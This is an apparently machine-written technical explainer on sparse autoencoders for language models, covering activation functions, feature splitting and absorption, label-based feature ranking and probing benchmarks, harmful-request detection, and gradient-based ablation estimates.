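# Learning and Selecting Task-Relevant Features in Sparse Autoencoders

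## Sparse autoencoders and what makes a feature relevant to a task

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It converts each internal state of the larger network into a short list of active units, then rebuilds the state from that list. The units are called features (some papers say "latents"), and the full set is called the dictionary. A dictionary may hold thousands or millions of features, of which perhaps fifty are active at once. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as apostrophes or Chinese text.

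Researchers use SAEs to study how language models work, to detect unwanted content and to change what a model writes. A given task usually needs only a few features, but a trained dictionary doesn't mark which ones. The user can search for them or train the dictionary so that they end up in a known place. Both approaches require a definition of "relevant", a word that has more than one meaning in this literature.

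### Hidden states and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds one vector per token, called the hidden state or activation vector. In the open model Qwen3-8B, this vector has 4,096 numbers at each of 36 layers, according to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team's release of SAEs for its own models. Each layer adds its result to a running sum called the residual stream, and most SAEs take their hidden states from this stream.

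*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) observes that in large language models, a single neuron, or one number in a hidden state, rarely seems to stand for a single concept such as French text or legal language. A typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. The paper explains this by superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the space and letting the directions overlap.

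*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example in which a two-dimensional hidden state represents red, green and blue as directions 120 degrees apart. When the state holds red alone, its dot product is 1 with the red direction and −0.5 with each of the others, so setting negative values to zero recovers red correctly. When the state holds red and green together, its dot products with those two directions drop to 0.5. This representation therefore works as long as the colours seldom occur together. Neither of the two coordinates corresponds to a colour. The paper's general condition is that there are far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

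### Encoding and rebuilding a hidden state

SAEs use sparse dictionary learning, a technique older than language models, to recover the directions packed into a model's hidden states. This should work if every hidden state is a sum of a few directions from a long list. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tried it on small models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and got features that scored as more interpretable than neurons or principal components.

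The encoder takes a hidden state $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ numbers and returns a code $\mathbf{f}$ of $m$ numbers, with $m$ much larger than $n$. The decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the hidden state:

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(E\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = D\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{c}$$

Training adjusts the encoder matrix $E$, the decoder matrix $D$ and the biases $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$. The activation function $\sigma$ sets most of the code to zero. Column $i$ of $D$ is the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ of feature $i$, so the rebuilt state is just a weighted sum of the directions of the active features, plus a constant. The loss has two parts,

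$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

where the squared distance is the reconstruction loss, $S$ is a penalty on codes that are not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that penalty counts.

In a small example, a dictionary has three features with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, and the encoder uses the same directions. For the hidden state $\mathbf{x} = (1.3,\ 1.6)$, the features have the values 1.3, 1.6 and $0.6 \times 1.3 + 0.8 \times 1.6 = 2.06$ before $\sigma$ is applied. The state lies almost exactly along the third direction, so a good sparse code would use only feature 3.

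| Activation function | Code | Rebuilt state | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | (1.3, 1.6, 2.06) | (2.54, 3.25) | 4.24 |
| ReLU, bias of −1.7 on each feature | (0, 0, 0.36) | (0.22, 0.29) | 2.90 |
| TopK with k = 1 | (0, 0, 2.06) | (1.24, 1.65) | 0.006 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1.8 | (0, 0, 2.06) | (1.24, 1.65) | 0.006 |

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone. With no bias, the overlap between directions switches on all three features and the rebuilt state is far too large. A bias of −1.7 silences features 1 and 2, but it also takes 1.7 off feature 3. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, describe this as the basic weakness of ReLU in an SAE: the same bias governs whether a feature is active and how strongly. (A trained ReLU dictionary would do better than these hand-set numbers, but the tension remains.)

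### Four ways to keep the code sparse

Early SAEs, including those of Cunningham and colleagues, combine ReLU with an L1 penalty, $S(\mathbf{f}) = \sum_i |f_i|$. Ideally the penalty would be the number of active features, L0, but that count changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. L1 does provide one, but it also shrinks the activations. With only feature 3 active in the example, the loss is smallest at $f_3 = 2.06 - \lambda/2$, which is always below 2.06, the value that reconstructs the state best. Halving every activation and doubling every decoder direction also halves the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, so training has to hold the directions at unit length or weight the penalty by their length.

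TopK drops the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest values for each hidden state and zeroes the rest, so the experimenter sets the sparsity directly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used TopK at OpenAI to train a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. At that size, many features tend to go dead, meaning that they stop activating on any input. Without countermeasures, the team saw up to 90% dead features. They cut the share to 7% in the largest dictionary by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a small extra loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the remaining error.

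A fixed $k$ gives every token the same number of active features, although some tokens are probably more complicated than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduces BatchTopK, which instead keeps the largest $n \times k$ values across a whole batch of $n$ hidden states. Some tokens then get one active feature and others more than 80. After training, the method switches to a single fixed threshold, estimated from the smallest values kept during training, so that a token's code doesn't depend on which other tokens are in its batch.

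JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold $\theta_i$. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass through unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train it with a true L0 penalty. The loss jumps as a threshold moves past a value, so there is again no slope. The average loss over many inputs does have a slope, which they estimate from the inputs whose values fall in a narrow window around the threshold. The drawback is that the experimenter cannot set the number of active features in advance and has to tune $\lambda$ to reach the desired number.

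The newer methods are close in reconstruction quality. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK beat TopK on both models they tested, and beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, BatchTopK reconstructed hidden states better than JumpReLU but usually disturbed the model's predictions more. For selecting features, it may matter more that TopK decides whether a feature is active by comparing it with the other features on that token, so the same value can count as active in one sentence and as zero in the next. For this reason, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) replaces TopK with a JumpReLU threshold when it uses features for classification.

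Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, and much of the work on feature selection starts from a public one. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the main open collections. Gemma Scope covers the Gemma 2 models and Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3, both with JumpReLU. Llama Scope covers Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-Scope covers Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, both with TopK. *Qwen-Scope* includes every layer of seven models, with 32,000 to 128,000 features per layer and $k$ of 50 or 100. Six of the seven are base models, and the other, Qwen3.5-27B, is instruction-tuned. He, Wang and colleagues also trained dictionaries on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models and promised to release the weights later.

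### An objective with no task in it

The loss contains only the hidden state, the rebuilt hidden state and the code. It has no term for a task such as spotting toxic comments, or for what the language model goes on to write. Cunningham and colleagues remark that their training "does not emphasize any particular task", and the same is true of all four variants above.

Training therefore favours a feature according to how much squared error it removes, averaged over ordinary text. A concept that is rare, or that moves the hidden state only slightly, removes little error, however much some task depends on it. Results from Gao and colleagues suggest how much a dictionary can miss. When they replaced GPT-4's hidden states with versions rebuilt from their 16-million-feature dictionary, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. On the more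 common scale, where zero means deleting the hidden state, the same dictionary scores 98.2%. They also point out that the two training goals stop being meaningful when taken to extremes. An infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token could rebuild everything perfectly and have no interesting structure.

Unsupervised dictionaries can still be useful for tasks. Gao and colleagues found that single features kept getting better at matching known concepts, such as sentiment, as training went on, even though the training used no labels. But information about which features serve a task has to come from outside the unsupervised loss. One can add it after training by scoring the dictionary's features, or during training by changing the loss, for instance by training a classifier on the code at the same time.

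### Three meanings of "relevant"

Papers on feature selection call a feature relevant on at least three different grounds.

1. *The feature predicts the label.* Its activation is high on texts that have the property and low on texts that lack it.
2. *The model uses the feature to produce its output.* The test is ablation: set $f_i$ to zero, which subtracts $f_i\mathbf{d}_i$ from the hidden state, let the model run on, and measure what changes.
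3. *Changing the feature changes behaviour as wanted.* The test is steering: replace the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ by $\mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{d}_i$, with the strength $\alpha$ chosen by the user, and look at what the model writes.

One reason these can differ is the architecture. Liu and Deng (2026) stress in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that a feature is a pair of vectors. The encoder's vector determines when the feature is active, the decoder's vector determines what it adds to the hidden state, and either can be meaningful without the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found that early-layer features mostly correspond to particular input tokens and late-layer features to particular output tokens. They did not find this division in Gemma 2, which uses the same token table for input and output. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides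 methods for explaining features into those based on what activates a feature and those based on what it promotes.

In a spelling experiment, some features were relevant only in the predictive sense. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters and then a new word, such as "dog", whose first letter the model had to supply. They read the hidden state at the new word's position, a few tokens before the model answers. Features that track the first letter appear there in both early and late layers. But after layer 17, attention, which copies information between tokens, has already carried the letter to the position where the model answers, so ablating features at the word's position has little effect. A "starts with D" feature at layer 20 can therefore label "dog" correctly and still play almost no part in the answer,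 which a ranking based on labels alone would not reveal. Steering the feature at that position would presumably have just as little effect.

Whether a feature is relevant in the steering sense also depends on what the person steering wants. He et al. looked for a feature that makes Qwen3 models refuse requests, and steered with it on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts. In the 4-billion-parameter model, refusals rose from 68.5% to 95% on unsafe prompts and from 3% to 52% on safe ones. This was progress towards their stated aim of making the model refuse everything, but the feature would be a poor one for an operator who wants only harmful requests refused. Steering with a random feature cut refusals of unsafe prompts to about 2%, so a change in behaviour is by itself weak evidence that a feature is related to that behaviour.

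Published work often mixes these senses of relevance. A common method for steering, which *Qwen-Scope* describes, compares average activations on texts with and without a property and takes the features with the largest difference. This selects features that predict the property and assumes they will also work for steering, which they often don't. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that features whose activations closely match their apparent concept are relatively ineffective for steering, even when they look relevant.

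### Feature splitting and feature absorption

All three senses are simplest to apply if each concept has one feature. Dictionaries often break that assumption, in two ways.

Feature splitting divides one concept among several narrower features. A larger dictionary, for example, may have separate features for algebra and geometry instead of one for mathematics. Chanin and colleagues found a clear case in Gemma Scope, where feature 7112 responds to tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and feature 7657 to tokens that begin with a capital "L". A search for the single best "starts with L" feature returns only one of the two and misses the tokens that activate the other.

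The remedy is to let the search return more than one feature. Chanin and colleagues train a simple classifier on the best feature, then on the best two, and so on, and treat a rise of more than 0.03 in F1 score as the sign of a split. (F1 combines the share of hits that are correct with the share of true cases that are found.) For "L" the score jumps when the second feature is added, and for "N" it stays roughly level. The pieces of a split concept are still easy to recognise, so splitting is mainly a problem for people who use only the top-ranked feature. Splitting seems to matter for steering too. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that taking only the top-scoring features is suboptimal, and argues for adding split features.

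Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a general feature fails to activate because a more specific feature activates in its place. Chanin and colleagues coined the term after studying feature 6510 in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. The feature looks like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not activate on the token "short", although the model can spell that word. Feature 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, activates instead.

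To test whether feature 1085 encodes that a word starts with S, the team compared it with a linear probe, a classifier trained on the hidden states. The feature's decoder direction is only about a fifth as aligned with the probe's "starts with S" direction as that of feature 6510, the main feature. But on "short", feature 1085 activates about five times as strongly as feature 6510 normally does, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the hidden state. Ablating feature 1085 affected the model's spelling far more than ablating any other feature. This effect almost disappeared when the team removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction before ablating it.

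The pressure for sparsity causes this. Every occurrence of "short" is also an occurrence of "starts with S", so representing the two concepts separately takes two active features. If the "short" feature also contains the "starts with S" direction, one active feature gives an equally good reconstruction. For two perpendicular directions of unit length, each present at strength 1, this reduces the L0 count from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty from 2 to about 1.41. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model with four known concepts. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one concept occurred only alongside another, the feature for the more general concept stopped activating on exactly the inputs that contained both.

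They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, hundreds in all, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. The true rate is probably higher than they reported, because they counted a case only when the main features were completely inactive and a single other feature clearly had the largest ablation effect.

This is worse than splitting for anyone searching for one feature per concept. A search by labels finds feature 6510, whose strongest examples all begin with S, so nothing looks wrong. But ablating it to remove the first letter leaves "short" unaffected. Selecting a few more features is unlikely to help much, because the missing cases are covered by features like 1085, which covers a single word and so scores badly as a detector of "starts with S", even though the model uses it for that word. Finding every such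 feature could mean checking the concept almost word by word, and Chanin and colleagues warn that explaining a model's behaviour may require many more features than expected.

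## Ranking features by how well they predict the label

Most searches of a trained dictionary start from labelled text. The user runs texts with and without a property through the language model, records the features' activations, and ranks the features by how well they separate the two groups. This requires no ablation or steering, so it is fast enough to score every feature in a dictionary. However, the ranking measures only how well features predict the label, and the model may barely use the features it finds, as in the first-letter experiments.

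### From labelled texts to a small classifier

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) use a typical version of the procedure in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They start with texts labeled 1 or 0, for example by whether a headline appeared on the front page. They run each text through Gemma 2 9B and encode the last token's hidden state at layer 20 with a Gemma Scope SAE, which gives each text one activation per feature. For each feature, they compute the absolute difference between its average activation on texts labeled 1 and on texts labeled 0. They then fit a logistic regression on the $k$ features with the largest differences, which gives each of these features a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability that the label is 1. This method is called $k$-sparse probing, and Gurnee and colleagues used it on individual neurons in 2023.

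Taking the absolute value also selects features that signal the absence of the property. For example, the best single feature for recognising male historical figures responds to references to women.

The best layer depends on the property. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, compared an early, a middle and a late layer in three Gemma 2 models on tasks such as jailbreak and toxicity detection, and the middle layers usually gave slightly better results. The pattern seems to be different for the language of a text. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, looked for features specific to Portuguese, German and other languages in Llama-3.1-8B and found that these features activate much more strongly in late layers.

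Kantamneni and colleagues found that larger values of $k$ gave better classifiers. They used $k = 16$ for interpretability and $k = 128$ for accuracy. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) sets $k$ automatically, using a method built for an image generator. The method first fits a classifier on the whole dictionary, then uses binary search to find the smallest $k$, up to 64, whose classifier reaches 95% of the full-dictionary classifier's accuracy. The search takes about six steps and assumes that adding features never lowers accuracy.

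Some of the top $k$ features may duplicate one another, so *AnyBottle* (2026) skips any candidate whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity above 0.6 with that of an already selected feature.

### Pooling activations over tokens

A feature has an activation on every token, but a label usually belongs to a whole text, so the user has to combine the feature's activations into one number per text. Suppose a feature for insults has an activation of 6 on one token in the middle of a six-token comment and 0 on the rest. The maximum is 6 and the mean is 1. If the same insult is in the middle of a 60-token comment, the maximum is still 6, but the mean drops to 0.1. In both cases the activation on the last token is 0.

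Last-token pooling can still work, because the last token is the only one whose hidden state can draw on the entire text. Kantamneni and colleagues chose it for this reason and because most probing studies use it. But the hidden state also encodes the last token, which is a weakness. In a dataset of texts written by humans and ChatGPT, they found a feature that separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The feature responded mainly to punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often.

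Max pooling suits a property that shows up in a few words. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in a progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found that it was generally the best choice for detecting harmful requests to a chat model, but that using only the token that ends the user's turn worked about as well. They suspect that the model gathers information about the request at that token. A feature has more chances to activate by accident in a long text, which presumably makes the maximum less reliable.

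Mean pooling suits a property that is present throughout a text. Wong and colleagues average over the tokens of each sentence, which makes sense for identifying the sentence's language, since nearly every word is evidence of it.

Gallifant and colleagues recommend binarised activations. They sum each feature's activations over the text, then replace the sum with 1 if it exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. This discards weak activations and makes each feature easy to interpret as on or off. Their formula sets the threshold at 1, but they also describe it as zero. With a threshold of zero, the sum, mean and maximum all give the same result, which is whether the feature was active anywhere in the text. With a threshold of 1, a weakly active feature can exceed it just because the text is long.

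They compared this with keeping only the 20 or 50 strongest activations on each token. Without binarisation, keeping 50 was sometimes slightly better, but binarising the full set came close to the best result and required no selection. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried binarised activations in their setup and found no significant benefit.

### Scores and where they disagree

Let $z_{ji}$ be the pooled activation of feature $i$ on text $j$. The difference of means is

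$$\Delta_i = \bar z_i^{+} - \bar z_i^{-},$$

where $\bar z_i^{+}$ is the average over texts with the property and $\bar z_i^{-}$ the average over texts without it. Rankings use its absolute value.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive text has a higher activation than a random negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_i = P(z_i^{+} > z_i^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(z_i^{+} = z_i^{-}).$$

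The Pearson correlation between activation and label is, for equally large groups,

$$r_i = \frac{\Delta_i}{2\,s_i},$$

where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the feature's activation over all texts. It is therefore the difference of means with the feature's scale divided out. The steering method CorrSteer also ranks features by correlation.

Mutual information measures how much knowing the activation $a$ reduces uncertainty about the label $y$:

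$$I_i = \sum_{a,\,y} p(a,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,y)}{p(a)\,p(y)}.$$

When the two groups are equally large, a feature that perfectly predicts the label has 1 bit of mutual information with it, and a useless feature has 0. Unlike correlation, mutual information can detect a feature that is weakly active on positive texts and either inactive or strongly active on negative ones. But for activations that are not binary, the user has to sort the values into bins, and the result depends on the bins.

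Suppose someone wants to find features for positive sentiment and has 500 positive and 500 negative film reviews. Three features each have an activation of 1 when active and 0 otherwise.

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on positive reviews | 300 | 60 | 250 |
| Active on negative reviews | 30 | 0 | 200 |
| Difference of means | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
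| Pearson correlation | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.27 | 0.063 | 0.007 |
| Precision | 91% | 100% | 56% |
| F1 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.53 |

Every score except precision ranks A first. The scores differ on B, which is active on only 12% of the positive reviews and none of the negative ones. AUROC barely distinguishes B from C, because B is inactive on most reviews of both kinds, so most pairs of a positive and a negative review are tied. B's mutual information score is almost nine times C's, but F1 ranks C above B because it heavily penalizes B for missing 440 positive reviews. In this respect B resembles the "short" feature from the spelling experiments.

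Whether B is a good feature depends on the use. If the same features ran on a stream with ten negative reviews for every positive one, A would be active on 300 of 500 positive and 300 of 5,000 negative reviews, so half its alarms would be false. B might still have no false alarms. The correlations move closer together, to 0.50 for A and 0.33 for B, while the difference of means and AUROC stay exactly as they were. (Zero errors in 500 reviews is also weaker evidence than it looks. It is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%, which would mean 30 false alarms among the 5,000.)

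Another problem with the difference of means is that it depends on how strongly a feature activates. If C activated at 10 instead of 1, its difference would be 1.0 and it would rank first, though it would be no better at telling the reviews apart. The other scores wouldn't change. Dividing each feature by its largest activation, as Baker does before fitting a classifier, would put C back in last place.

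Each of these scores is computed from a single feature, so they can't show whether two features are useful together. The table would be the same whether the 60 positive reviews on which B is active were all among the 300 that A finds or all among the 200 that A misses. But a rule that calls a review positive when either feature is active would find 300 positive reviews in the first case, the same as A alone, and 360 in the second, with no extra false alarms.

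L1-penalised logistic regression scores the features jointly. It fits one weight $w_i$ per feature by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_j(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}_j + b)}\right) + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|,$$

with labels $y_j$ of 1 and −1. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features. A feature keeps its weight only if it improves the prediction given the others. This also means that among near-duplicates the regression may keep one and drop the rest, somewhat arbitrarily, so a weight of zero doesn't show that a feature is unrelated to the label.

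Smith and colleagues tried both approaches on harmful requests. They ranked features by difference of means, and separately adjusted $\lambda$ until about $k$ features remained, then refitted the classifier on those features without the penalty. The results were similar, so on that task at least, the choice of score mattered less than the toy example might suggest.

Features can sometimes be selected without a labelled negative group. Wong and colleagues take about 100 sentences in a language and keep the features that are active on all of them. Many of these features respond to punctuation or spacing and would be active in any language, so the team drops every feature that is also consistently active on randomly generated token sequences. This removes nearly all the features, typically leaving fewer than five per language. The method works less well for English, possibly because the model's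 general concepts are mixed up with its representation of English.

### Choosing features by their descriptions

Public dictionaries often come with a short description of each feature, written by a language model after reading texts on which the feature is active. Someone without labelled data can search these descriptions for features relevant to the task. Semantic search turns the task and every description into vectors and returns the descriptions closest to the task. A language model can also grade each description, for instance as irrelevant, partly relevant or directly relevant, but this is slower.

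Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, use this kind of selection to generate training data. GPT-4o-mini picks out the features relevant to a task, and the system finds which of them never activate on the existing data and writes new examples to activate them. The share of relevant features that a dataset covers correlated with performance after training at 0.95. This suggests that the selected features contain useful information, though it doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini found all the right ones.

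Feature descriptions can also help filter features ranked by labels. Kantamneni and colleagues took the eight features with the largest difference of means on each of three tasks and had OpenAI's o1 rank their descriptions by relevance to the task. For detecting the phrase "living room", o1 ranked "mentions of living rooms" first and "objects and materials related to scientific experiments" last. Keeping only the top feature raised AUROC on shifted test data by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on a task about logical entailment. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that the third task, recognising politicians, needed all eight features.

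Searching for features by their descriptions is unreliable because the descriptions are often wrong. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search for Italy would have missed it. A description can also be right but too broad. The "living room" feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 on their French translations. It did not activate on the French phrase at all, a limit missing from its description, "mentions of living rooms".

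### A test on 113 datasets

A good ranking gives the best classifier one can build from a few features. Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether that classifier is better than one trained directly on the hidden state.

In ordinary conditions there is little reason to expect so. The SAE computes its code from the hidden state, so the code can't contain any information about the label that the hidden state lacks, and keeping 16 features discards more. But the team thought that a short list of meaningful features might help when the data are poor, because a classifier with fewer and better inputs has less opportunity to fit noise. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks and tested this under four difficult conditions:

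- scarce data, with between 2 and 1,024 training examples;
- class imbalance, with positive examples making up between 5% and 95% of the data;
- label noise, with up to half of the training labels flipped;
- covariate shift, where the test texts differ from the training texts, for example by being in another language or by naming cartoon characters instead of historical figures.

The competing methods, which used the raw hidden states, were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees (XGBoost) and a small neural network. With several SAEs and several values of $k$ to choose from, an SAE classifier would sometimes win by luck. The team therefore ran a "quiver of arrows" test, in which they imitated a practitioner who tries many methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They did this with and without SAE classifiers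 among the options, and compared the results on test data.

With plentiful, balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. With scarce or imbalanced data it picked SAE classifiers for up to 40 tasks, again with no average gain. Under label noise and covariate shift the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so the team compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression. The SAE classifier did no better under label noise and often did worse under covariate shift. The main results also held on Llama-3.1-8B.

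Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE features, using max pooling on a single dataset about biological misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues looked into this on 60 of their datasets. SAE classifiers that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets, and max pooling raised this to 19.6%. But the baselines were still reading only the last token. The team then added a probe that can also read the whole text,

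$$\sum_t a_t\,(\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{v}), \qquad a_t = \mathrm{softmax}_t(\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{q}),$$

where $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the hidden state at token $t$, the vector $\mathbf{q}$ determines how much each token counts and $\mathbf{v}$ detects the property. The SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%.

The same issue affects the most positive result for SAE features. Gallifant and colleagues report that binarised SAE features reach F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90 on toxicity in several languages, against 0.80 to 0.85 for hidden states. They take SAE features from every token but hidden states from only the last one, so some of the gap could be due to pooling.

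Gallifant and colleagues' results also give little support for selecting features, since the best-scoring method keeps the entire dictionary. Using only the features with the largest difference of means scored 0.75 to 0.80 in the same comparison. But in a separate test that averaged over layers and over transfers between languages, the small selections had a higher mean score and varied less. Gallifant and colleagues leave the conflict with Kantamneni and colleagues to future work.

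Better dictionaries haven't clearly changed this so far. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight improvement over time that was not statistically significant. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tests ConSDL, a training method that makes dictionaries more consistent across training runs, on the same 113 tasks. With the best one or five features, ConSDL performs about as well as the strongest SAEs.

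### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues reached a similar result on one practically important task, recognising harmful requests to a chat model. Their training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. They added jailbreaks, texts meant to get around a model's refusals, to some of the harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent by asking only for the number of words. The test set came from different sources and used jailbreaks and innocent instructions, such as putting the text in capitals, that the classifiers had not seen.

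An ordinary linear probe did better on the new data than classifiers that used a few SAE features. The team had expected the reverse, because a classifier with few features would have less room to pick up accidental patterns. The linear probe was close to perfect on both the new data and data like the training set. SAE classifiers with five or more features were also close to perfect on data like the training set, but noticeably worse on the new data. Further training the SAEs on chat conversations helped, especially for classifiers with a single feature, but did not close the gap.

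Smith and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the probe combines many weaker signals that no short list of features covers. Alternatively, the model may represent the concept, but the SAE failed to learn it. A probe on the reconstructed hidden states was usually slightly worse than one on the originals, which shows that the reconstruction loses some relevant information. These findings, together with negative results from other groups, led the team to give SAE research lower priority.

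In the discussion below their update, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected to treating the result as a verdict on SAEs. He argued that the experiment tests whether sparse classifiers, which depend on only a few concepts, generalise better than dense ones, and that they might not even with a perfect dictionary. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote both negative studies, replied that a small gap would not have bothered him, but that a large one suggests the SAE did not find the right concepts.

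I think Marks is right about what the experiment can prove, but that doesn't help someone who needs a detector.

 For that purpose, the linear probe was more accurate and cheaper to build.

### Finding concepts that nobody specified

In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) accept the negative results but argue that they concern the wrong kind of task. In detection, the user already knows the concept and can train a linear probe on labelled examples of it. SAEs are more useful, they say, when the user wants to discover the concept. Their example is a researcher who has headlines and click counts and wants to know which properties attract clicks. A linear probe can predict the clicks, but it returns a single unnamed direction, whereas a ranked dictionary returns a list of candidate properties, such as surprise or economic inequality,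 that a person can read and test.

The same procedure can rank features whether the user reads the top ones or adds them up into a classifier. Smith and colleagues read the top features for their own data and noticed that one of the best at separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before running their main comparison, and the corrections probably helped the linear probe as well.

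Kantamneni and colleagues also found labelling errors in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. An SAE feature that responds to ungrammatical text kept activating on sentences labelled as grammatical, and many of them did contain errors. But they later found that neither discovery required an SAE. Ordinary logistic regression could identify the same CoLA sentences, and they could recover the punctuation problem in the ChatGPT dataset by running a linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at where it responded most. In their post about the paper, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels add that the work was considerably easier with SAE features because tools for browsing them already existed, and that the probe method would probably fail if the accidental pattern were only the second or third most important one.

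The division between known and unknown concepts isn't absolute either. Peng and colleagues acknowledge increasingly good results on known concepts, especially when cost matters. Wong and colleagues provide a 2026 example for language, a concept the user can name in advance. Steering with their few selected features controlled the output language better on average than the competing steering methods, across three models and twelve languages. This result is about steering, so it doesn't contradict the finding that linear probes are better detectors.

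Marks describes a case between these two, in which a user knows which concept a classifier should ignore but has no labelled data that separate it from the intended one. In a dataset of biographies, for example, gender may go together with profession in every labelled biography, so there is no way to tell from the data which of the two a probe has learned. A person can still read the features' descriptions and remove the features about gender, without any new labels. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words also works well on that dataset, which makes the demonstration weaker than it first appeared. Another participant in the discussion doubts that this situation would come up often, because the effort spent on interpretability could go into collecting better data.

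## Ranking features by their effect on the model's output

To find the features a model uses, and not just those that predict a label, researchers change a feature and measure the effect on the output. This doesn't require labelled texts, as long as the user can specify which output matters.

### From ablation to a gradient

The most direct test is ablation. The user picks a metric $m$, for example the logit of the correct answer, which is the score the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. The model runs once as normal and once with feature $i$ removed from the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$. The effect of removing the feature is

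$$\Delta m_i = m(\mathbf{h} - f_i\mathbf{d}_i) - m(\mathbf{h}).$$

A negative effect means that the feature was supporting the answer.

Testing each feature's effect takes a separate forward pass. Inactive features add nothing to the hidden state, so the user can skip them, but a 200-token prompt with 50 active features per token still has 10,000 activations to test. Testing 1,000 such prompts would take ten million passes.

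A gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once. The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{h}} m$ is a vector that holds the slope of $m$ along each coordinate of the hidden state, and one backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, produces it for every token. For a small change $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to the hidden state, $m(\mathbf{h} + \boldsymbol{\delta}) \approx m(\mathbf{h}) + \boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{h}} m$. Ablation is the change $\boldsymbol{\delta} = -f_i\mathbf{d}_i$, so

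$$\Delta m_i \approx -f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{h}} m).$$

Suppose feature A has an activation of 3 and its decoder direction has a dot product of 0.02 with the gradient. Feature B has an activation of 0.5, but its dot product is 0.8. Removing A changes the metric by about −0.06, and removing B changes it by about −0.40. B has almost seven times as large an effect on this output even though A is six times as active.

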